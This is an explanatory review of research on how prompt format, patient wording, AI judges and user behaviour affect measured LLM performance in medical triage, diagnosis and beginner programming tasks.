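### Twenty-five attempts at one asthma case

Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera published the first version of their critique in March 2026. ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia, where they work, so they tested five general models through the developers' programming interfaces. They had language models write 17 new scenarios under a physician's direction, including one about asthma and one about ketoacidosis.

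In the exam condition, each model received every scenario in three wordings: a structured one like the original study's, a realistic patient message and a very short patient message. Five runs of each made 1,275 trials. The researchers then sent the two patient-style messages again, without answer rules or other instructions, for another 850 trials. Two AI judges sorted these free-text replies into the four levels.

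With patient-style messages, the models chose the right triage level in 63.6% of trials when the exam rules were included and in 70.1% when they were not. With the experts' structured wording and the exam rules, they were right in 68.0% of trials, only about 2 percentage points below the result for patient-style messages without the rules.

The most striking result came from an ablation, an experiment that changes one component at a time to see what it contributes. The researchers kept the asthma case the same and changed how the models had to answer. These are the numbers of runs in which each model recommended emergency care:

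| Model | Forced letter | Free text | All the exam rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 12 of 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Differences this large can't be due to chance. A smaller test on the asthma and ketoacidosis cases suggests that requiring a letter as the answer mattered more than the other rules. When GPT-5.2 had to answer with a letter, it got 5 of 10 right with or without the ban on outside information, the ban on questions or the word limit. It got all 10 right when it could answer in free text.

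GPT-5.2 and the two Gemini models could therefore recognise this asthma attack as an emergency, but an evaluator who saw only their letter answers would have concluded otherwise. This is the best evidence in the dispute that a format chosen by medical experts can understate a model's capability.

### How a letter can change the recorded advice

The answer scale has no option for a patient who should see a doctor within hours. Option C allows a wait of up to two days, and option D means going to the emergency room now. Suppose a model's advice is to be seen today, and to go to the emergency room if the inhaler stops helping. If the model must answer with a letter, it has to choose C or D and leave out the condition. If it answers in free text, the judge has to choose the letter. The model and the judge may choose differently, so the recorded level can change even when the advice doesn't.

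A different format can also change the advice itself. The experiment generated a new reply for each format, so the results can't show how much of the difference came from the advice and how much from the rounding.

Asking for a confidence level doesn't reveal which letters were close calls. In the original study, ChatGPT Health's average confidence was 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong, and confidence didn't predict accuracy among responses to the same case. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), which also required a letter from A to D, recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbots had rated their confidence as high in all of them.

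### Results that don't fit a simple story

Requiring models to answer with a letter didn't always make them fail, even in the same asthma scenario. When the patient message was very short, all five models followed the exam rules and still chose emergency care in all five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 failed all five runs with the longer, realistic message.

The asthma result doesn't explain the average gain from free text across the 17 scenarios either. The two Claude models gained the most (14.7 points for Sonnet and 10.6 for Opus), although the letter had made no difference to them in the ablation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had gone from 0 to 25 correct, lost 0.6 points overall.

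The critics also ran the original study's prompts for the symptoms-only versions of asthma and ketoacidosis, in all 16 variations. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, despite having to choose a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 7 of 16 asthma prompts and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis prompts. On ketoacidosis, it was right in 1 of the 8 prompts where a friend or relative played down the symptoms and in all 8 of the others. GPT-5.2 thus passed the original asthma case after failing the critics' version, while Opus did the reverse.

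The critics' test differed from the original study in other ways. Their ketoacidosis patient was much sicker, having gone three days without insulin, and was vomiting and breathing rapidly, so the models' perfect record on that case is little evidence of how they would do on the milder original. Their scale was also reversed, with A as the emergency level. And the exam condition included a system prompt that the free-text condition lacked, so the 6-point gain can't be attributed to the answer rules alone.

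### The original cases in four formats

The current version of the critique adds a second and better experiment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran one variation of each of the 60 original cases on six models, with two runs per case in most formats. An AI model rewrote each case in a patient's words without adding or removing facts. A physician checked the rewrites and found problems in eight, which the team replaced. The researchers could then change the wording and the answer format separately. Overall accuracy was as follows:

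| Wording of the case | Letter required | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient's words | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time, answers in free text scored slightly lower than answers given as a letter. The difference was nearly 6 points and statistically significant with the patient's wording, but too small to distinguish from chance with the original wording. Scores were also about 3 points higher with the experts' prompt than with patient-style messages answered in free text, the reverse of the first experiment. Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that natural conversation doesn't generally "rescue" triage. In the title of their first version, they blamed the evaluation format, "not model capability", which they changed to "not only model capability" in the new title.

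On the four emergency cases, the format made a bigger difference. The table shows how often the six models recommended going to the emergency room. Where the two AI judges disagreed, it gives both counts:

| Case | Original prompt | Original wording, free text | Patient's words, free text | Patient's words, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis with measurements | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
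| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 1 or 5 of 6 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma with measurements | 12 of 12 | 5 or 6 of 6 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 16.7% | 35.4% | 50.0% | 20.8% |

Removing the answer rules more than doubled the measured under-triage rate, and putting the case in a patient's words as well tripled it. By coincidence, the last free-text figure almost matches the original study's 51.6%. Every free-text reply that counted as under-triage had received a C. For ketoacidosis without measurements, the models typically said the symptoms looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency room if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The researchers had told the judges to score the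 main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so the judges often gave these replies a C. In one set of six replies, one judge counted one emergency recommendation and the other counted five.

When models chose a letter, they rounded down in the first experiment but mostly rounded up in this one, where the judges rounded down. An evaluator therefore can't correct for this by always preferring one format.

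Both experiments relied on AI judges, which is a weakness. In the second, the two judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the models tested. A physician on the team reviewed 24 replies, chosen to include many difficult ones, and then re-examined 15 disputed ones. The physician agreed in all 15 with at least one judge about what the model had literally recommended, but the physician's own view of the right triage level matched the original answer key in only 6.

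Some of the measured failure may therefore come from the answer key. The physician didn't accept that the emergency room was the only defensible choice for an asthma patient who could still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. If the physician is right, 28 of the original 33 errors are open to question. But three physicians produced the original key using published guidelines, and the objection comes from one physician on the critics' team. A larger independent panel would be a better way to settle the disagreement than testing more prompts.

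The prompt with all the original rules scored higher overall than either free-text format and came within 3 points of the best of the four formats, so it can't have understated these six models' average ability by much. The evidence for understated capability is limited to particular cases that some models failed under a format experts had designed but solved under another.

A more elaborate clinical prompt does not reliably solve the problem either. Fraile Navarro and colleagues put a long instruction before the patient-style messages, asking the model to act as an experienced frontline clinician and to distinguish how serious a condition was from how urgently it needed care. GPT-5.3 Instant's score rose from 74.2% in free text to 90.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 66.7%. Each model ran only once with the new instruction, which also changed the answer options, but differences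 of 14 to 16 points are large for 60 cases.

### The same cases inside small open models

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of the format effect in three small open models, whose internal activity researchers can inspect. With the patient-style wording, the effect again varied by model. Requiring a letter answer lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B from 71.7% to 55.0% but raised that of the larger Gemma 3 12B from 71.7% to 81.7%. Qwen3-8B also did better with letters, but the gain was too small to rule out chance.

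In most of its extra errors, the smaller Gemma chose B when the answer was C. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level, its accuracy rose to 69.8%, close to its free-text score. The cause was an interaction between the original pairing of letters and levels and the model's tendency to give certain recommendations, not just a bias toward the letter B.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. These worked almost perfectly on activity recorded while the model was reading the case, whichever format followed, but less well on activity recorded just before it answered. The paper concludes that the format probably has its effect when the model selects an answer, after it has read the case.

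Part of this evidence follows automatically from how these models process text. They read from left to right, so answer rules at the end of a prompt can't affect how they read the case before it, as the paper acknowledges. The classifiers also weakened about as much before free-text answers as before letter answers, so the weakening alone can't explain why the formats gave different results. When the researchers altered features linked to the format inside the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed.

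### Testing a model and testing a product

A model accessed through a programming interface receives only what the researcher sends. A product such as ChatGPT Health may add the developer's own instructions, web search, a patient's records and safety features, and users can answer its questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested the models without the product, so their results can't show what ChatGPT Health would have done with a different prompt.

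On the reference variation of all 60 cases, under the original rules, ChatGPT Health was right 80.0% of the time, close to the six models' 81.8%. It did much worse than they did on the asthma case with measurements. All six models chose the emergency room in both runs, while ChatGPT Health chose C on the same prompt and in 13 of the 16 variations of that case. Having to answer with a letter can't fully explain the difference, because the six models had to do so too. Most of them ran with high reasoning settings, which may account for some of it.

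ChatGPT Health's explanations are also evidence that its errors didn't come only from having to choose a letter. In one asthma response, it described a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient wasn't breathing well enough, but then played this down because the patient could still speak in full sentences. The format put the explanation before the letter, so ChatGPT Health had already argued for waiting before it chose C.

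Testing the underlying model can't reveal failures that appear only in the product, such as a fault in ChatGPT Health's crisis banner. The banner, which directs people to a suicide and crisis hotline, appeared for only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, it appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results added. Rounding between C and D doesn't explain this fault.

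An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said the product is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. In the critics' second experiment, 37% of free-text replies asked the patient at least one question, and 60% made going to the emergency room depend on information the model didn't have. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a later triage benchmark, argues that the best first response to a vague description of symptoms can be a few targeted questions with brief safety advice, which the original rules excluded.

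But further conversation can make the advice worse. *SIM-UT* (2026) used simulated patients to test medical triage chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma, a medical model. The chatbots correctly identified emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child, but withdrew the urgent advice when the simulated patient played down the symptoms without giving new facts. Before further development, the chatbots kept to their advice in only two of nine scenarios for Kenya. Afterwards, those built on ChatGPT and MedGemma did so in all nine. OpenAI's point about follow-up questions is therefore a good reason to test whole conversations, but we can't assume that the results would be better.

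Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose writing the patient's answers in advance, so that models can ask questions and all receive the same facts. Running such a test on ChatGPT Health now would not establish what the January version could do, because the product has since changed. OpenAI announced a new model in June, described in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) as better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. In July, the company extended the feature to all eligible US adults and let ChatGPT use connected medical information in everyday conversations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* (2026). The original team plans to test updated versions, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). Repeating the January prompts alongside any new ones would help separate the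 effects of changes in the product from those of changes in the test.

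## Patients and doctors who prompt medical chatbots themselves

In the triage dispute, Fraile Navarro and colleagues had language models write the patient-style messages. Real patients have to decide what to mention and how to interpret the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both steps in a randomised experiment with 1,298 UK adults. The chatbots did well when the researchers gave them the cases directly. But people who used the same chatbots did no better than people who searched the web or relied on what they already knew, and in one respect they did worse.

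### Ten scenarios, three chatbots and a control group

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and revised each one until they agreed on the best course of action. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios described the patient's lifestyle and medical history in more detail than necessary, so participants had to pick out the relevant details. Four other doctors, who didn't know the agreed answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

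Participants imagined that they were the patient and chose which healthcare service they needed from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. They also named the medical conditions that had led them to that choice. Their answer about conditions counted as right if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before replying) or no chatbot. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and they mostly used a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses. To score the models on their own, the researchers gave each one the full text of every scenario and asked it the same two questions, 60 times per scenario.

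| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone (average) | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |
| Control group | 47% | about 43% |

The control group's figures come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*. The paper's summary describes the chatbot users as no better than the control group, which understates how much worse they did at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). The groups differed significantly on this measure but not on the course of action.

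The models weren't very good at choosing a course of action on their own, so they could not have helped their users much with it. Llama 3 alone chose correctly 48.8% of the time, and its lead over its users was too small to distinguish from chance. The users' failure to name a condition needs more explanation, because the models alone could almost always name one.

Participants didn't seem to notice the problem. Those who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes.

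### Where the right answer was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, which makes it possible to split the loss into two stages. These are the shares of cases with at least one relevant condition:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
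| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, the score fell by 29 percentage points from the first stage to the second, and by at least another 31 from the second to the third. Command R+ scored lowest alone and highest in conversation. Its lead in conversation is within the margin of error, but the standalone scores clearly didn't predict which model would give users the most relevant suggestions.

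The first drop comes partly from missing information. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that 16 began with only part of the information needed. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked. One user given the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. With only 30 transcripts, the true share of incomplete openings could be anywhere from about 35% to 70%.

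Weak questions also contributed. Several users mainly asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which call for a yes or no rather than a list of possible causes, but the standalone prompt was a direct request for the relevant conditions. A user who asks only whether to see a doctor may get good advice that never names a condition, which would count as a loss at the first stage.

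The models made mistakes too. In two transcripts, a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user gave more details. In two others, the model focused on an unimportant term in the user's message, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people with the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, sent GPT-4o similar descriptions of a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only one mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a classic warning sign of such a bleed, so missing information may explain some of the difference.

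Poor prompting can't explain the second drop, because by then the model had already mentioned a relevant condition. Even with perfect prompts, users would still have had to pick out the right suggestion and include it in their answer. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* attributed the poor results to how the volunteers prompted the chatbots, but prompting accounts for at most about half of GPT-4o's loss.

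The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% would have been relevant, so their own judgement added very little. Some participants did better. One noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms of a kidney stone, corrected it and reached the right answer. Another held back a piece of information and used it later to check the model's suggestions.

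The scoring probably exaggerates the overall loss, since an answer needed only one match to count as correct and wrong conditions weren't penalized. A model that lists five possible conditions has five chances to match the doctors' list, while a person who writes down one condition has only one. But the scoring can't explain why chatbot users did worse than the control group, because both groups answered the same question in the same form.

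### Exam questions and simulated patients

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so developers usually rely on cheaper tests. Bean and colleagues checked whether two of these tests would have predicted their results.

The researchers first selected 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, the exam benchmark used to test Medprompt, and gave them to the three models with five worked examples. For all 30 combinations of model and scenario, the exam score was higher than the share of users who named a relevant condition. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users gave the right answer. The exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with the users' results, but this finding is less certain because some scenarios had very few matching questions. The brain-bleed scenario had ten, and a score of 80% on ten questions has a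 standard error of about 13 percentage points.

In the second test, GPT-4o replaced the participants. It received a scenario and instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, discuss the symptoms with one of the three chatbots in everyday language, and then answer the two questions. The researchers ran 300 of these conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. Real users with chatbots named a relevant condition less often than the human control group, which did so in 47% of cases. A developer who compared only the simulated patients with the control group would have wrongly concluded that chatbots help people identify their condition.

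Simulated patients also behaved too consistently. For the course of action, 26 of the 30 combinations produced either ten right answers out of ten or none. Real people given the same scenario describe it in different ways, and some succeed while others fail.

Simulations could still be useful if they showed which scenarios people would find hard. Bean and colleagues tested this with a regression, in which a slope of 1 would mean that a 10-point difference between two scenarios for simulated patients matched a 10-point difference for people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for the course of action and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions, where no relationship was visible. Each slope is based on only ten scenarios and has a wide margin of error, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

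This was one simulator with one prompt, and a better one might come closer to real behaviour. Its instructions prohibited inventing symptoms but didn't make it forgetful, vague or distracted. But until somebody checks a simulator against people, high scores from simulated conversations are weak evidence of how patients will fare. For example, *Multi-agent Self-triage System with Medical Flowcharts* (2025) reports that a chatbot followed official medical flowcharts with 99.1% accuracy over 37,200 simulated exchanges. This is good evidence that the chatbot can interpret the kinds of answers its simulator produces, but patients may answer differently.

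### Doctors who used GPT-4 and GPT-4 alone

Doctors know which facts matter and can judge a reply, so one would expect them to lose less of a chatbot's capability than the public does. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 50 US doctors in late 2023. All of them could use their normal resources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT. They had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 can't have seen them in training.

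Doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The estimated benefit was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8, which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92%.

The researchers prompted GPT-4 themselves for that last result. They revised the prompt repeatedly, following published advice to give details of the task, its context and the instructions. The final prompt was zero-shot and used the same wording for each case, followed by the full case description and questions. A doctor on the team entered it three times per case and left the replies unchanged.

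Goh and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have done better alone than doctors using it because language models are sensitive to how they are prompted. They propose either training doctors to write prompts or building ready-made prompts into clinical software. According to *AI Outperforms AI-Assisted Doctors in Diagnostic Reasoning*, a news report on the trial, many of the doctors had used ChatGPT like a search engine, typing short questions instead of entering the whole case.

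That explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, says the doctors may also have stuck to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, and that all these explanations remain hypotheses. Nobody measured how often GPT-4 gave the doctors the right diagnosis before they submitted a different one.

The scoring may also have favoured GPT-4. Listing findings for and against three possible diagnoses earned up to 12 of the 19 points for each case, and the final diagnosis earned only 2. A doctor in a hurry may leave out findings that seem obvious, but a model can list them all in seconds. GPT-4's score is also imprecise because it is based on 18 answers to six cases. Its lead over the doctors without it was 16 percentage points, with an interval from 2 to 30. If the team refined its prompt on those same six cases,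 GPT-4's 92% score would be somewhat inflated.

GPT-4 did help doctors with managing a patient's care, such as choosing tests and treatments. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 doctors on five cases of this kind, and those with GPT-4 did significantly better than those without it, NEJM Journal Watch reported. But the benefit seems to have been small. Epocrates, a medical reference service, gives median scores on management cases of 41% for doctors with GPT-4 and 34% for doctors without it. A later model scored 89% on its own, but the doctors had no access to that model, so the comparison can't be used to measure how much performance was lost when doctors did the prompting.

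### Training doctors or writing the prompt for them

A trial in Pakistan acted on the first of Goh's proposals. All the participating doctors received 20 hours of training in using AI tools, including how to recognise the tools' mistakes. The trial's registration, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), lists prompt engineering and evaluating a model's output among the topics. The researchers then randomly assigned some of the doctors to use GPT-4o. According to LUMS, the university in Lahore whose researchers led the trial, 58 doctors took part, and those with GPT-4o averaged 71%, compared with 43% for those with only conventional online resources.

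A gain of 28 points is far larger than the 2 points in Goh's trial, but it is unclear how much of it came from the training. Both groups in the trial with the larger gain had been trained, so it measured the effect of giving GPT-4o to trained doctors, not the effect of the training. The doctors also used a newer model than those in Goh's trial, and the group without it scored 43%, compared with 74% in Goh's, which left much more room for improvement. Isolating the effect of training would require comparing trained and untrained doctors using the same model on the same cases.

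Even after 20 hours of training, the doctors using GPT-4o scored lower on average than GPT-4o alone, though they did better than the model in 31% of cases. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the study, said these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) took most of the prompt-writing away from the doctors. They gave 70 US doctors a customised version of GPT-4 with built-in instructions for working through a diagnosis. A facilitator showed the doctors how to paste in the whole case, so they could no longer leave out a symptom or ask too narrow a question. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other group wrote down its own answers first and pasted those in too, and the model then summarised where the two assessments agreed and disagreed.

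Everett and colleagues used the same scoring scheme as Goh. The results of the three trials were as follows (Goh's figures are medians and the others are averages):

| Trial | Who wrote the main prompt | Doctors without the model | Doctors with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Doctors, without training | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| LUMS | Doctors, after 20 hours of training | 43% | 71% | Above the doctors with the model |
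| Everett and colleagues | Researchers | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% or 90% |

The model alone outscored the doctors using it by 16 points in Goh's trial and by 2 to 8 points in Everett's. Everett's paper gives two figures for the model alone, 90% in its summary and 87% in its results. The smaller gap in Everett's trial is the best evidence that the doctors' own prompts accounted for much of the loss in Goh's. It isn't conclusive, because no group of doctors in Everett's trial used ordinary ChatGPT as they chose, and the built-in instructions changed how the doctors worked as well as what the model received. Doctors who answered first and then consulted the model could also have gained a little from looking at the case twice.

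A complete prompt can still include information that does harm. The built-in instructions told the model to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's answers. Everett and colleagues saw signs in the transcripts that the diagnoses the doctor had pasted in still influenced the model's own list. If so, the model could repeat a doctor's wrong first impression as a second opinion. The doctors who saw the model's analysis first also did better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

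### Old models, acted symptoms and chatbots that ask first

The patient study may be out of date, because Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024 and today's models are much better at medical questions. They accept that newer models would probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether patients would benefit. Better medical knowledge could do little to reduce GPT-4o's first drop, since the model already named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it had the full scenario. Newer models would have to get better at finding out what users haven't told them and at making the most important suggestion hard to miss.

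The participants were also acting as patients, so they knew only what the scenario said, whereas someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts and can answer questions about it. A real patient also has more reason to make an effort than a volunteer paid £2.25. But participants had a clear written description to work from, and none of them were in pain or frightened. It is hard to say which way these differences would shift the results overall.

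A more basic objection to the comparison with the standalone model is that the model received a complete case, which doctors had written and revised until the right course of action was unambiguous. No patient could be expected to provide that. The 94.7% therefore measures GPT-4o's performance after someone has taken the patient's history. Goh and colleagues make the same point about their own cases, which clinicians had selected and summarised. A fairer test of the chatbots would have included a group of participants who described their symptoms to a doctor by text message. Some of the first drop might have appeared in that group too, although a doctor would have asked questions.

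Google researchers have tested what happens when the chatbot asks the questions. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, offered a symptom-checking chatbot to users of the Fitbit health app who had real symptoms, and 13,917 of them completed a conversation. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this was not a current model either. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five sets of instructions for the chatbot:

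- The baseline only told it to stick to health topics and give a list of possible diagnoses, so the user led the conversation much as in an ordinary chatbot.
- Two versions told it to take a medical history as doctors learn to, covering matters such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. One used fixed questions and the other could skip irrelevant ones.
- Two versions let it choose its own questions. One updated its list of diagnoses after every message, and the other gave a list only at the end.

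An answer counted as right if the chatbot's top five diagnoses included the one the person later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. All four interviewing versions were significantly more accurate than the baseline, by 27.6% on average. The versions based on standard medical questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own questions in 72.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. The users were the same kind of people throughout and none had learned to write better prompts, so the improvement came from a few lines of instructions from the developer.

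Breda and colleagues attribute the fall in Bean's study largely to incomplete or wrong information from users, which interviews could fix. But they scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, not what users concluded from it, so their experiment addresses only the first of the two drops. A longer interview might even make the second drop worse if it leaves the user to choose among five possible diagnoses.

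The size of the improvement is uncertain too. About 40,000 people enrolled, and only 1,228 of those who finished a conversation reported a usable diagnosis. If the longer interviews drove away people with vague complaints or little patience, the interviewing versions would have had easier cases. Breda and colleagues found that people who reported a diagnosis were similar in age, sex and weight to the other participants, but the two groups may still have differed in how clearly they described their symptoms.

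According to Breda and colleagues, all the major consumer chatbots still let the user lead the conversation. Current models do ask some questions unprompted, as they did in the triage experiments, but they usually give their advice in the same message. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) proposes measuring whether models ask the key questions first and correct unsafe plans, and compares models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with and without a short added instruction. Even a model that did both perfectly would need testing with people. The most useful repeat of Bean's study would give one group a current chatbot that interviews them and another group the same chatbot in its ordinary form, then score what the participants decide to do.

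## What inexperienced users leave out of their prompts

In the medical trials, poor prompts and ignored advice both lowered the results. Other researchers have isolated the effect of the prompts by collecting them from inexperienced users, running them on models and scoring only the output. Much of this work concerns programming, where a computer can run the resulting code to check whether it works.

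### 1,749 descriptions of simple programs

*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from 1,749 prompts by 80 students at three US institutions, all of whom had taken one programming course. Each student saw the name and inputs of a function (a small, self-contained piece of a program) and a few tests showing the correct output for certain inputs. The student then described the function in English, and OpenAI's Codex model wrote the code. If the code failed a test, the student could try again or move on.

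Most of the 48 problems came from introductory courses, so the students should have been able to write the programs themselves, but they struggled to describe them. Of 637 first attempts, 187 (29%) produced working code, and further attempts brought the share of solved problems to 58%. An expert's description had worked with Codex on every problem, but the researchers had chosen descriptions that worked, so 100% isn't a fair estimate of how often experts succeed.

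To turn the prompts into a benchmark, two experienced teachers first removed 74 failed prompts whose authors had misunderstood the problem. Each of 12 models then wrote 200 programs per prompt, and its score was the average share that passed all the tests. These are some of the scores, in percent, next to those on HumanEval, a standard programming benchmark with one expert-written prompt per problem:

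| Model | First attempts that had failed | First attempts that had worked | Later attempts that had worked | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Llama Python 34B | 12.7 | 73.5 | 64.7 | 53.3 |
| Phi-1 (1.3B) | 12.6 | 59.2 | 36.4 | 51.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.8 | 44.8 | 47.4 | 48.1 |
| StarCoderBase 15.5B | 8.7 | 65.3 | 51.7 | 30.4 |
| StarCoderBase 1B | 2.0 | 24.9 | 13.0 | 15.2 |

Phi-1 nearly matched Code Llama on HumanEval but fell 28 points behind on prompts that students got to work after earlier attempts had failed. Babe and colleagues suggest that Phi-1's textbook-style training data helped it with expert prompts, but beginners don't write that way. Someone choosing a model for a beginners' course by its HumanEval score could therefore pick the wrong one.

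The columns group prompts by whether they had worked with Codex, so no single column shows how well a model would serve the students overall. An average of the two first-attempt columns, weighted by number of prompts, roughly estimates how each model would score on a beginner's first try. The estimate is about 31% for Code Llama, 26% for Phi-1 and 21% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

None of the 12 models scored above 14% on the failed prompts, so most of those failures weren't specific to Codex. But some prompts succeeded by luck. One student asked for alternating capital letters, starting with the first letter in words of odd length and the second in words of even length. The prompt worked on the first try, yet StarCoderBase produced at least seven different functions from it. A student whose prompt succeeds by luck can easily draw the wrong lesson about what makes a good prompt.

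### A grocery bill with one missing fact

Beginners may fail because they use the wrong words or because they leave out information. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024) studied 120 beginners, who tended to blame their wording. An earlier version of the StudentEval paper (Babe and colleagues) gave this explanation some support, finding that prompts containing the word "return" succeeded more often. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested both explanations on the same students' prompts.

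To examine the second explanation, the researchers took 290 sequences of attempts at 33 problems. Experienced teachers listed the facts each problem's description should contain, drawing on the experts' descriptions and on students' successful prompts. They then recorded which facts each student's first prompt included and whether each edit added, removed or reworded any.

One problem asks for the total of a grocery bill. The teachers listed eight facts:

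1. The first input is a list.
2. Each entry in it has a certain structure (item, quantity and price).
3. The second input is the sales tax.
4. Multiply each price by the quantity.
5. Add up the results.
6. Apply the sales tax.
7. Round to two decimal places.
8. Return the total.

In the first test, the customer buys six eggs at $0.99, one milk at $1.49 and two loaves of bread at $3.50, with 7% tax. One student solved the problem in two attempts, paraphrased here:

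| Attempt | Prompt | Total in the first test |
|---|---|---|
| First | You get a list of lists and a tax rate. In every inner list, multiply the second item by the third. Add these up, then multiply by the sales tax plus 1. | 15.4401 (wrong) |
| Second | The same, plus: if the result has more than two decimal places, shorten it to two. | 15.44 (right) |

The student may not have mentioned rounding because a cashier would round the total without being told. Neither attempt told the model to return the total, but it did. Beginners find it hardest to guess which missing details the model will fill in correctly. Another student reworded the prompt, described the list again and added the missing multiplication, but gave up without mentioning rounding.

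Complete prompts did much better than incomplete ones. The figures for Codex are the share of students' final prompts that worked in the original experiment, and the others come from running those prompts on newer models:

| Model | All facts present | At least one fact missing |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 90% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |

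These gaps probably overstate the effect of adding a missing fact. The teachers built their lists partly from successful prompts, so those prompts were bound to include some of the listed facts. Difficult problems may also have more facts to leave out and be harder to code even from a perfect description.

The students' edits are better evidence. When a student's attempts went in a circle, back to an earlier wrong result, the student eventually succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 72% otherwise. Two-thirds of the edits in these circles only reworded existing facts or changed their level of detail. Of the 44 sequences that broke out of a circle, 13 did so with a new fact, 20 with more detail about an old one, and only 7 with a trivial change.

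Lucchetti and colleagues tested wording by swapping technical terms in 953 prompts, such as changing "integers" to "whole numbers", and leaving everything else the same. They tried 65 substitutions on GPT-4o mini and two Llama models. Replacing students' unusual terms with standard ones never reliably improved the results. Replacing standard terms with unusual ones sometimes made the results worse, but only four of these harmful swaps affected GPT-4o mini: "set" for a list, "set of characters" for a string of text, and "print" or "display" for "return".

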